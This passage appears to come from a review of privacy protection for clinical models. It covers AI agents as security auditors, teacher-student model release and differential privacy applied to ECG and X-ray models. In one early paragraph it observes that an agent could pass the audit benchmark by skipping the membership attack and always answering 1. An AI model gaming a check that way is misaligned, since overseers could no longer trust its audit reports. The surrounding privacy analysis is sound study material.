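Few hospitals have staff who can run such an audit, so *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do it. Each agent received a trained clinical model, a patient dataset and written instructions, and had to program four security tests, including a membership inference attack. The six tasks covered three kinds of clinical model on breast cancer and intensive care data. Three AI models attempted each task three times, for a total of 54 runs.

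Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each passed all 18 runs, for a total of $12 and $8 respectively. GPT-4o passed 11 of its 18 runs and cost $27. In five of its seven failures, it ended the session without writing a report. Stronger agents are now available, so cost and basic programming skill are unlikely to prevent a hospital from auditing its models.

The test is much weaker evidence of whether the agents can judge privacy. Eniolade gave them pseudocode for every attack, so they did not have to choose an attack that suited the model. The membership attack was not meant to give results for individuals. It used only four shadow models and measured average accuracy over at most 200 members and 200 non-members, so it could have missed a few highly exposed patients.

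The marking was also lenient for this part. Eniolade converts the attack's accuracy, a, into a resistance score of 1 − 2(a − 0.5), so an attack no better than guessing gives a score of 1. The correct scores for the six tasks were between 0.965 and 1.000, and answers within 0.10 counted as right. An agent that skipped the attack and answered 1 every time would have passed.

Membership inference counts for 25% of each model's overall security score, which is out of 100. A model that revealed every member but did perfectly on the other three tests would score 75, which is "conditional" rather than unfit for use on Eniolade's scale. A hospital could reasonably have an agent write and run the code for an audit, but it should specify a stronger attack, ask for results for each patient and report membership inference separately.

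### Releasing a student model

An organisation can also keep its original model private and release a second one that never trained on its patients' records. The original, called the teacher, labels a set of public documents, and a student model learns to reproduce those labels. *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* (Kehl, Jee and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. The teachers trained on the centre's scan reports and doctors' notes to recognise outcomes such as a growing tumour, then labelled de-identified documents from MIMIC-IV to train the students.

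The students worked well, with a diagnostic AUC above 0.90 for every outcome at both Dana-Farber and a second cancer centre in New York. When the researchers used a general language model as the teacher instead, the students were mostly worse.

The privacy evidence is much weaker. The researchers trained an attack on an overfit teacher and got an AUC of 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.82. The student they then tried to train from that teacher failed to learn, and its outputs settled at constant values. The attack on this student had an AUC of 0.55, with an interval of 0.43 to 0.66.

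A model that gives everyone the same output reveals nothing about who was in the training data, but it also cannot recognise a growing tumour. The attack also used the notes' labels, so any difference between 0.55 and 0.50 must have come from those labels or from chance. The two intervals also overlap. Most importantly, the researchers report no attack on the working student models, the ones a hospital would want to release.

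Aerni and colleagues' tests show that a useful student can leak information. One of their five defences trains the student only on artificial images, which another program generates with the teacher's help. The attack detected 72.2% of the mislabelled images at a false positive rate of 0.1%, even though the student had never trained on any of them. Information about those images must have reached the student through the artificial images or the labels the teacher gave to the artificial images. This defence had looked like one of the most private when they averaged over all images.

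Kehl and colleagues' method is probably safer, because their public documents came from another hospital and did not depend on the teacher model. The student model could still learn something about a Dana-Farber patient if a public document described a very similar case and the teacher's label reflected what it had memorised about that patient. Attacking a working student model, with a focus on unusual patients, would test whether this happens.

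Using several teachers does not necessarily solve the problem. SELENA, another defence that Aerni and colleagues tested, trains teachers on different parts of the private data and labels each record using only teachers that did not train on it. The attack detected 13.8% of mislabelled images, but 52.7% when the data could also contain a copy of the same image with the right label. Some of the teachers that labelled the copy had trained on the mislabelled version, and they passed its wrong label on to the student. Repeat ECGs from one patient could have a similar effect, so a hospital using this method should assign all of a patient's recordings to the same teachers.

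## Differential privacy and what it guarantees to a participant

Hiding scores, limiting queries and training student models can be tested only against attacks that somebody has thought to try. In differential privacy, the developer adds a measured amount of noise during training, which provably limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### The limit on membership inference

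Let A be a training procedure that uses random noise, so that the same data can produce many different models. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that D includes one extra patient's record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and if the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any result can become when the patient takes part. If ε is 0.1, adding the record makes no result more than about 11% likelier, apart from the small exception that δ (delta) allows.

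That exception can be serious for the person it affects. A procedure that published each record with probability δ, and did nothing else with the data, would satisfy the definition even with ε at 0. With 20,000 patients and a δ of 1/20,000, it would expose one patient on average. Developers therefore usually set δ below one divided by the number of records (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020, *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*).

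The limit on membership inference follows in one step. For some models the attacker would answer "member", and for the rest "non-member". Let S be the set of models that lead to "member". If the patient's record was in the training data, the chance of getting a model in S is the attack's TPR. If it was not, the chance is the FPR. Putting these into the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

When δ is negligible, a positive result can therefore multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) states this bound in terms of the attacker's starting probability. The table shows the resulting limits.

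| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest probability of membership, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | No useful limit | No useful limit | 97% |

At an ε of 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so at an FPR of 1% the formula limits the TPR only to 2,981%, which is no limit because a TPR can't exceed 100%.

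The formula also gives a lower bound on ε from an attack's results. LiRA detected 27.6% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% on Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier. The detection rate is 276 times the false positive rate, and the natural logarithm of 276 is about 5.6, so no training procedure with an ε below about 5.6 could produce that result.

Humphries and colleagues combine the definition with its swapped version to show that the attacker's advantage, TPR minus FPR, is at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). At an ε of 1 this bound is 0.46, so the attacker in the fair-coin game is right at most 73% of the time. At an ε of 0.1 the attacker is right at most 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

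### Why the interface does not matter

The definition covers the finished weights, so it also covers the scores, embeddings, explanations and reconstruction errors that anyone could calculate from them. If a pattern of replies leads an attacker to answer "member", the models that would give those replies form a set S, to which the inequality applies. *DIME* (2026), which introduces an attack on image generators, describes the guarantee as independent of the attack used.

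A differentially private model's guarantee holds however many queries it receives, because the noise is added during training and every reply comes from the same noisy weights. Averaging many replies cannot remove this noise, though it can defeat rounding, which, like other limits on outputs, comes with no such guarantee.

The guarantee covers only what the developer produced with a differentially private algorithm. If a service searches the original training records to show doctors similar patients, the guarantee doesn't cover those search results. The privacy loss from repeated releases also adds up. If a hospital retrains on the same patients every month with an ε of 1 and releases each model, simple addition gives a guarantee of only ε = 12 after a year.

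### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training as follows.

1. The software draws a random batch of training records.
2. For each record separately, it computes the gradient g, a list of numbers showing how the loss on that record would change with each weight.
3. It clips each gradient by shrinking any that is longer than a fixed length C down to C. In symbols, it multiplies g by min(1, C/‖g‖).
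4. It adds the clipped gradients together and then adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σC.
5. It divides by the batch size and uses the result to update the weights.
6. A program called a privacy accountant works out the total ε so far, and training stops before the total passes the chosen limit.

Clipping ensures that one record can change the total by no more than C, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. Both are needed because an unusual ECG could produce an unclipped gradient large enough to stand out through the noise, and an attacker could still see the effect of a clipped gradient if no noise were added.

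The noise is large. One of Knolle and colleagues' private ECG models had 1.9 million weights, and noise added to that many numbers has a length of about 1,378 × σC. When σ is 1, that is longer than the sum of 1,000 clipped gradients can be. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and tends to cancel out, while the useful part of the gradients keeps pointing in similar directions. This is also why private training usually benefits from large batches and many patients.

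The accountant starts with the guarantee for one step and combines it over all the steps. Adding up the steps would greatly overstate the total privacy loss, partly because a random batch leaves most records out, so accountants use tighter formulas. These formulas assume a particular procedure. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes a variant that divides by the number of records actually in the batch. That number can depend on whether a patient took part, so the standard calculation may not cover this variant.

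### Protecting a record or protecting a person

The guarantee depends on how D and D′ are allowed to differ. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) distinguishes example-level privacy, where the datasets differ by one example, from user-level privacy, where they differ by everything derived from one person. It warns that example-level privacy may not protect people whose examples share features. This warning applies to heartbeat data, because one patient's heartbeats share features.

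Suppose a hospital cuts a patient's 24-hour ECG into ten-second windows starting every five seconds, which gives about 17,280 windows, and trains a model with an ε of 0.001 per window. That ε is very strict for a single window, but hiding the patient's participation requires a comparison with a dataset that has none of those windows. Each window removed can change the probability of a training result by a factor of up to e^0.001. Over all 17,280 removals, the patient's ε is 17.28, which allows the probability to change by a factor of up to e^17.28, or about 32 million.

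This rule is called group privacy. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) gives it for people who contribute up to k examples, with ε growing to kε and δ growing by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). In this example the factor is about 32 billion, so even a δ of one in a million rises far above 1 and is meaningless as a probability.

Simple group privacy can overestimate the privacy loss of DP-SGD. *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* (2022) finds that the loss can grow with the square root of the number of records, which here would mean a factor of 131 instead of 17,280. That result uses a different measure of privacy loss, so a hospital cannot just multiply its ε by 131.

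A better solution is to clip by person. At each step the software draws a batch of patients instead of windows, averages the gradients from some of each patient's windows, and clips the average to C. A patient with 17,280 windows then has no more influence on the step than a patient with one, and the accountant's ε applies to the whole person. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses this method on emails and caps how many of each user's emails count in a step.

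*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compared clipping by person with group privacy at the same ε. Clipping by person generally produced better language models, especially when ε was small. Group privacy was easier to add to existing software because developers did not have to change how the data were loaded.

Clipping by person can also leave the training signal much smaller than the noise. SHAREE, the largest dataset in Wang and colleagues' ECG audit, would give about 2.4 million windows but has only 139 patients. Even if every patient were in every batch, their clipped gradients could add up to at most 139 × C, about a tenth of the length of the noise in the example above. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which trains a medical dialogue model, notes that protecting all of a patient's data at the same ε typically requires more noise or fewer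 training steps. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (2021) shows that recruiting more people helps more than collecting more data from each. A day-long recording is therefore much less useful for private training than its number of windows suggests.

### What happened on real ECGs

Knolle and colleagues tested record-level differential privacy in their audit of seven datasets. On ECGs and mammograms, attacks on individual patients became less successful as ε fell. At an ε of 1, however, some patients had an attack AUC above the limit that the guarantee implies for a single record. The guarantee still holds, because it covers single records and those patients could have several in the training data. The researchers conclude that fully protecting every patient requires patient-level privacy.

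In a later study of memorisation, Knolle and colleagues compared the two units directly on the large ECG collections from Beth Israel and Massachusetts General. They achieved patient-level protection in the simplest way, by keeping only each patient's most recent training record. This cut the Beth Israel training set from 475,512 ECGs to 146,332 and the Massachusetts General set from about 6.1 million to 1.8 million.

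With record-level protection, training on a patient's old ECGs changed the model's predictions for a substantial share of later ECGs, even at an ε of 1. With patient-level protection, the researchers found at most two affected later ECGs in the Beth Israel collection at any ε from 1 to 1,000. They found none in the other collection, even among the ECGs used for training. Part of this improvement may come from discarding repeat recordings, which give a model more chances to memorise a patient. The test did not measure whether attacks would succeed.

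Patient-level protection also assumes that the hospital can tell which records belong to the same patient. If a patient appears twice under different identifiers, an ε of 1 becomes 2 for that patient, and the ceiling on TPR at an FPR of 1% rises from 2.7% to 7.4%.

### When different people's records are related

Differential privacy can protect a participant less when relatives are also in the dataset, because removing one person's data leaves similar data behind. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) gives the example of twins whose data are known to be identical. If each twin has a guarantee of ε, the limit on what an attacker can infer about either one is 2ε rather than ε. If everyone in a dataset of n people had perfectly correlated data, the limit could grow to nε.

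Humphries and colleagues tested a milder form of this on privately trained classifiers. They took all the members from one group and all the non-members from another, then compared the results with those from a random mix of the groups. When the groups were clusters of similar people in US census data, the attacker's advantage was close to 1 for ε of 1 and above, although the formula's limit for independent records is 0.46 at ε = 1. With heart disease data from four hospitals, attacks also did much better when all the members came from one hospital.

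In another test, Humphries and colleagues trained one model with an ε of 0.01 on women only, and another without differential privacy on equal numbers of men and women. The attacker had a similar advantage against both. The attack on the first model presumably worked by telling women from men, so it would also have labelled women who never took part as members. They stress that this does not break differential privacy, since the training met the definition throughout. Their test measured something different from what the definition covers, as did the ECG audit, which took its non-members from other datasets.

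Researchers disagree about whether differential privacy assumes independent records. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) quotes several papers claiming that it does, and reports that Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, called such statements false. McSherry's position fits the definition better, because the inequality in the definition compares training with and without one person's data, and it holds however closely that data resembles anyone else's. Independence is needed only for the stronger claim that an attacker can learn little about the person from any source.

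*Improving Utility for Privacy-Preserving Analysis of Correlated Columns using Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) illustrates the difference with a chess club whose members are usually in the same place at meeting time. Anyone who learns where the other members were can guess where the last one was. Differential privacy does not guarantee protection against that guess, and the paper suggests that it may not be a privacy violation. Stricter definitions, such as dependent differential privacy, account for these relationships, but the developer has to know or estimate how strongly the records are related.

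The ordinary definition of differential privacy limits how much more someone could learn about a patient if the patient contributes an ECG, which is the right measure for a patient deciding whether to take part. It does not protect against what the model would have revealed without that ECG.

### The cost in accuracy

Georgios Kaissis, a senior author of the Munich studies, calls differential privacy an effective safeguard. DP-SGD adds its noise to the weight updates, and private models are often less accurate, including those in Knolle and colleagues' own ECG study. Kaissis's description, quoted by TUM, of small changes to the training data that "do not affect the model's calculations" is therefore too generous.

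Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) proves this for publishing averages of many measurements, the problem behind Homer and colleagues' DNA test. When there are more measurements than people, any method much more accurate than the standard private one allows an attack that almost always identifies at least one member. In a study of 1,000 people, that attack's false positive rate would be at most 1 in 2,000. The theorem concerns averages, not neural networks, but it shows that cleverer noise cannot always prevent the loss of accuracy.

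In medical imaging, the accuracy lost to differential privacy depends heavily on the model's initial weights. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) trained chest X-ray classifiers on five datasets with an ε of at most 1. The table gives their diagnostic AUC, and its last row shows training without differential privacy for comparison. DINOv3 is a general-purpose image encoder.

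| Starting point | VinDr-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest | UKA-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.522 | 0.529 | 0.502 | 0.534 | 0.518 |
| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.594 | 0.672 | 0.592 | 0.749 | 0.732 |
| DINOv3 | 0.779 | 0.689 | 0.637 | 0.757 | 0.799 |
| Trained on medical images of the same kind | 0.905 | 0.780 | 0.737 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| Random weights, no privacy | 0.515 | 0.649 | 0.529 | 0.737 | 0.765 |

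Models trained privately from random weights learned almost nothing. On all five datasets, private training that started from a model already trained on X-rays gave better results than non-private training from random weights.

*Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) reports that a model pretrained on ImageNet had an AUC of 0.888 without privacy and 0.745 at an ε of 1. A model pretrained on MIMIC medical images lost less, falling from 0.900 to 0.839 at a stricter ε of 0.7. Training a new classifier on the private models' features raised these private AUCs to 0.825 and 0.872, so much of the loss came from how the models used their features rather than from the features themselves. A hospital that trained the new classifier on its own patients' records would have to train it privately as well to keep the guarantee.

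ECG results are less encouraging. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices*, Akyol, Szeląg and colleagues (2026) trained models to reconstruct normal ECGs and flag any recording with a large reconstruction error. They divided 6,294 normal recordings between ten simulated hospitals, each of which added its own noise. One type of model had an AUC of 0.741 without differential privacy, 0.640 at an ε of 24, 0.633 at 8, and 0.610 at both 4 and 1.

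Akyol and colleagues explain that at the stricter privacy settings the noise overwhelmed training, and the model reconstructed every input as roughly the average ECG. Dividing the data among hospitals made this worse, since the smallest had only 27 recordings. They recommend an ε of 4, but their results give little reason to prefer it to 1, which was about as accurate and puts a far lower limit on how well an attack can succeed. Their guarantee covers a single recording, not all of a patient's recordings, and they did not test the models against membership inference attacks.

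### Why contrastive encoders are harder to protect

DP-SGD relies on each record affecting only its own gradient. In contrastive training, each record also affects the other records' gradients, because the loss compares every record with all the others in the batch. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* that adding one record to a batch of B can change each of the B existing gradients by up to 2C, where C is the maximum gradient length after clipping, and add a new gradient of length up to C. The noise must therefore hide a total change of up to (2B + 1)C. For a batch of 2,048, that is 4,097 times as much as in ordinary DP-SGD.

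Clipping the whole batch as a single gradient reduces the change one record can cause to 2C, but it also limits the batch's useful signal to C. Li and colleagues instead divide each batch at random into groups of about 16, compare records only within a group, and clip each group's gradient separately. Each record then affects only one group, so the change it can cause stays at 2C, while the signals from 128 groups can add up.

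The next table shows the accuracy of a simple classifier on the resulting embeddings. The untrained encoder had random weights and used no private data. EuroSAT contains satellite images, and Camelyon contains microscope images of tissue.

| Dataset | Untrained encoder | Private encoder, ε = 1 | Private encoder, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.0% | 81.5% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.6% | 37.6% | 42.3% |
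| EuroSAT | 50.5% | 52.3% | 59.1% |
| Camelyon | 69.7% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The private encoders outperformed earlier private methods, but at an ε of 1 they were only 2 to 8 percentage points better than an encoder that had learned nothing. The guarantee covers released weights and embedding services, but Li and colleagues point out that it does not protect a person who contributes several records. A hospital could perhaps fix this by putting all of a patient's windows into the same group, though Li and colleagues did not try it.

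A masked autoencoder's reconstruction loss for one ECG does not depend on any other ECG, so standard DP-SGD works without changes. However, Akyol and colleagues' results suggest that reconstruction may be especially sensitive to noise.

### Who loses the most accuracy

Clipping shrinks the largest gradients, which often come from unusual patients whom the model does not yet handle well. Suppose one patient in a batch of 100 has a rare abnormality and a gradient of length 10, while the other 99 have gradients of length 0.5. The rare patient's gradient makes up about 17% of the combined length, and clipping at a length of 1 reduces that share to about 2%. Clipping hides this patient's participation, but it also makes the model slower to learn the abnormality.

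*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) explains that because each record's contribution is limited, a very small group can contribute only a little to each update, and larger groups may overwhelm it. Under-represented patients, who are often the most exposed to membership inference, therefore gain the most from differential privacy but may also be the most disadvantaged by it.

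There is little evidence on how large this effect is in medicine. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, found that researchers had studied fairness much less than accuracy. It also found that accuracy often dropped sharply, or training failed, at an ε of around 1. Chest X-ray and CT models were less affected than models for tissue samples, skin images or speech disorders, largely because those had smaller or more varied datasets. A hospital that trains a model with differential privacy should report accuracy separately for each patient group, since a good average could hide a large loss in a few groups.

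Knolle and colleagues remain optimistic that strong guarantees can come with minimal loss of accuracy, and cite several studies as evidence, including *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, by Ziller, Mueller and colleagues. They also think their own ECG study overstated the loss of accuracy, because it discarded most of the recordings and used limited tuning. But Knolle told Physics World that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* states more broadly that most, if not all, deployed machine learning models have no formal privacy protection.

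### Whether a large epsilon is worth anything

Developers often choose a large ε to keep their models accurate. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that the formal guarantee fades as ε grows, and notes that some applications use values above 50. Any remaining protection comes from the noise itself, so the developer has to measure it by attacking the model, although the main appeal of a formal guarantee was that it made such tests unnecessary.

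A process can satisfy differential privacy and still reveal most of the sensitive data. In one simple survey method, each person answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 90% and lies otherwise. This satisfies differential privacy with an ε of about 2.2, as *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026) points out, but anyone who assumes an answer is true will be right 90% of the time. The same paper gives the ε of the 2020 US census as about 19.6.

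DP-SGD usually protects participants much better than its worst-case guarantee. *DIME* reports that earlier tests on image generators adapted to small datasets found known attacks ineffective at standard values of ε. Humphries and colleagues describe similar findings for classifiers when members and non-members came from the same population. They also describe a tool that chooses ε by measuring how well attacks perform. In Knolle and colleagues' largest ECG collection, patient-level training left no detectable trace even at an ε of 1,000, a value at which the formula puts no meaningful limit on an attack's success.

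The gap exists because the proof assumes an attacker who may know every other record in the dataset and see every noisy update during training. An outsider with a finished model knows far less. Clipping also helps at any value of ε, because it limits the influence of the unusual records that a model would otherwise memorise most.

Differential privacy with a large ε can withstand known attacks, but MemGuard once looked safe on the same kind of evidence. This success also varies between datasets. At an ε of 1,000, Knolle and colleagues' patient-level models still showed detectable changes on as many as 74,070 training ECGs from Beth Israel. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* cites evidence that membership inference against two methods of generating synthetic tables kept getting stronger as ε rose to 1,000.

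Some large values of ε still offer limited protection. An ε of 8 does not limit an attack with an FPR of 1%, but at an FPR of 0.001% it caps the TPR at about 3%, plus δ. An attacker searching a whole city for a few patients needs an FPR that low, so an ε of 8 offers some protection against such a search. It offers almost none to someone whom the attacker already considers 50% likely to be a member. A hospital that uses a value this high should audit the model patient by patient, as it would with any unproven defence.

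### What differential privacy does not cover

Differential privacy protects the people whose data trained the model, but not people whose data the model processes later. If a clinic sends a new patient's ECG to an encoder trained with differential privacy, the embedding can still reveal the patient's sex, identity or disease.

Differential privacy does not hide facts about a whole cohort. A differentially private model trained at a heart failure clinic can still learn what heart failure looks like, which may help someone diagnose people who never went there. It also might not hide which hospital supplied the data. Removing one patient barely changes the model, but a hospital may contribute 10,000 patients, and removing them all could change it a great deal. Under the basic group privacy bound, a patient-level ε of 1 becomes an ε of 10,000 for that hospital.

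The guarantee also covers only the stage of training that used differential privacy, which is why Tai's private classifier did not protect the encoder it was built on. The most accurate private X-ray classifiers started from models already trained on medical images, so the patients in those images may have no protection. A developer who reports a small ε for such a classifier should also state whose data trained the starting model and whether those people had any guarantee.
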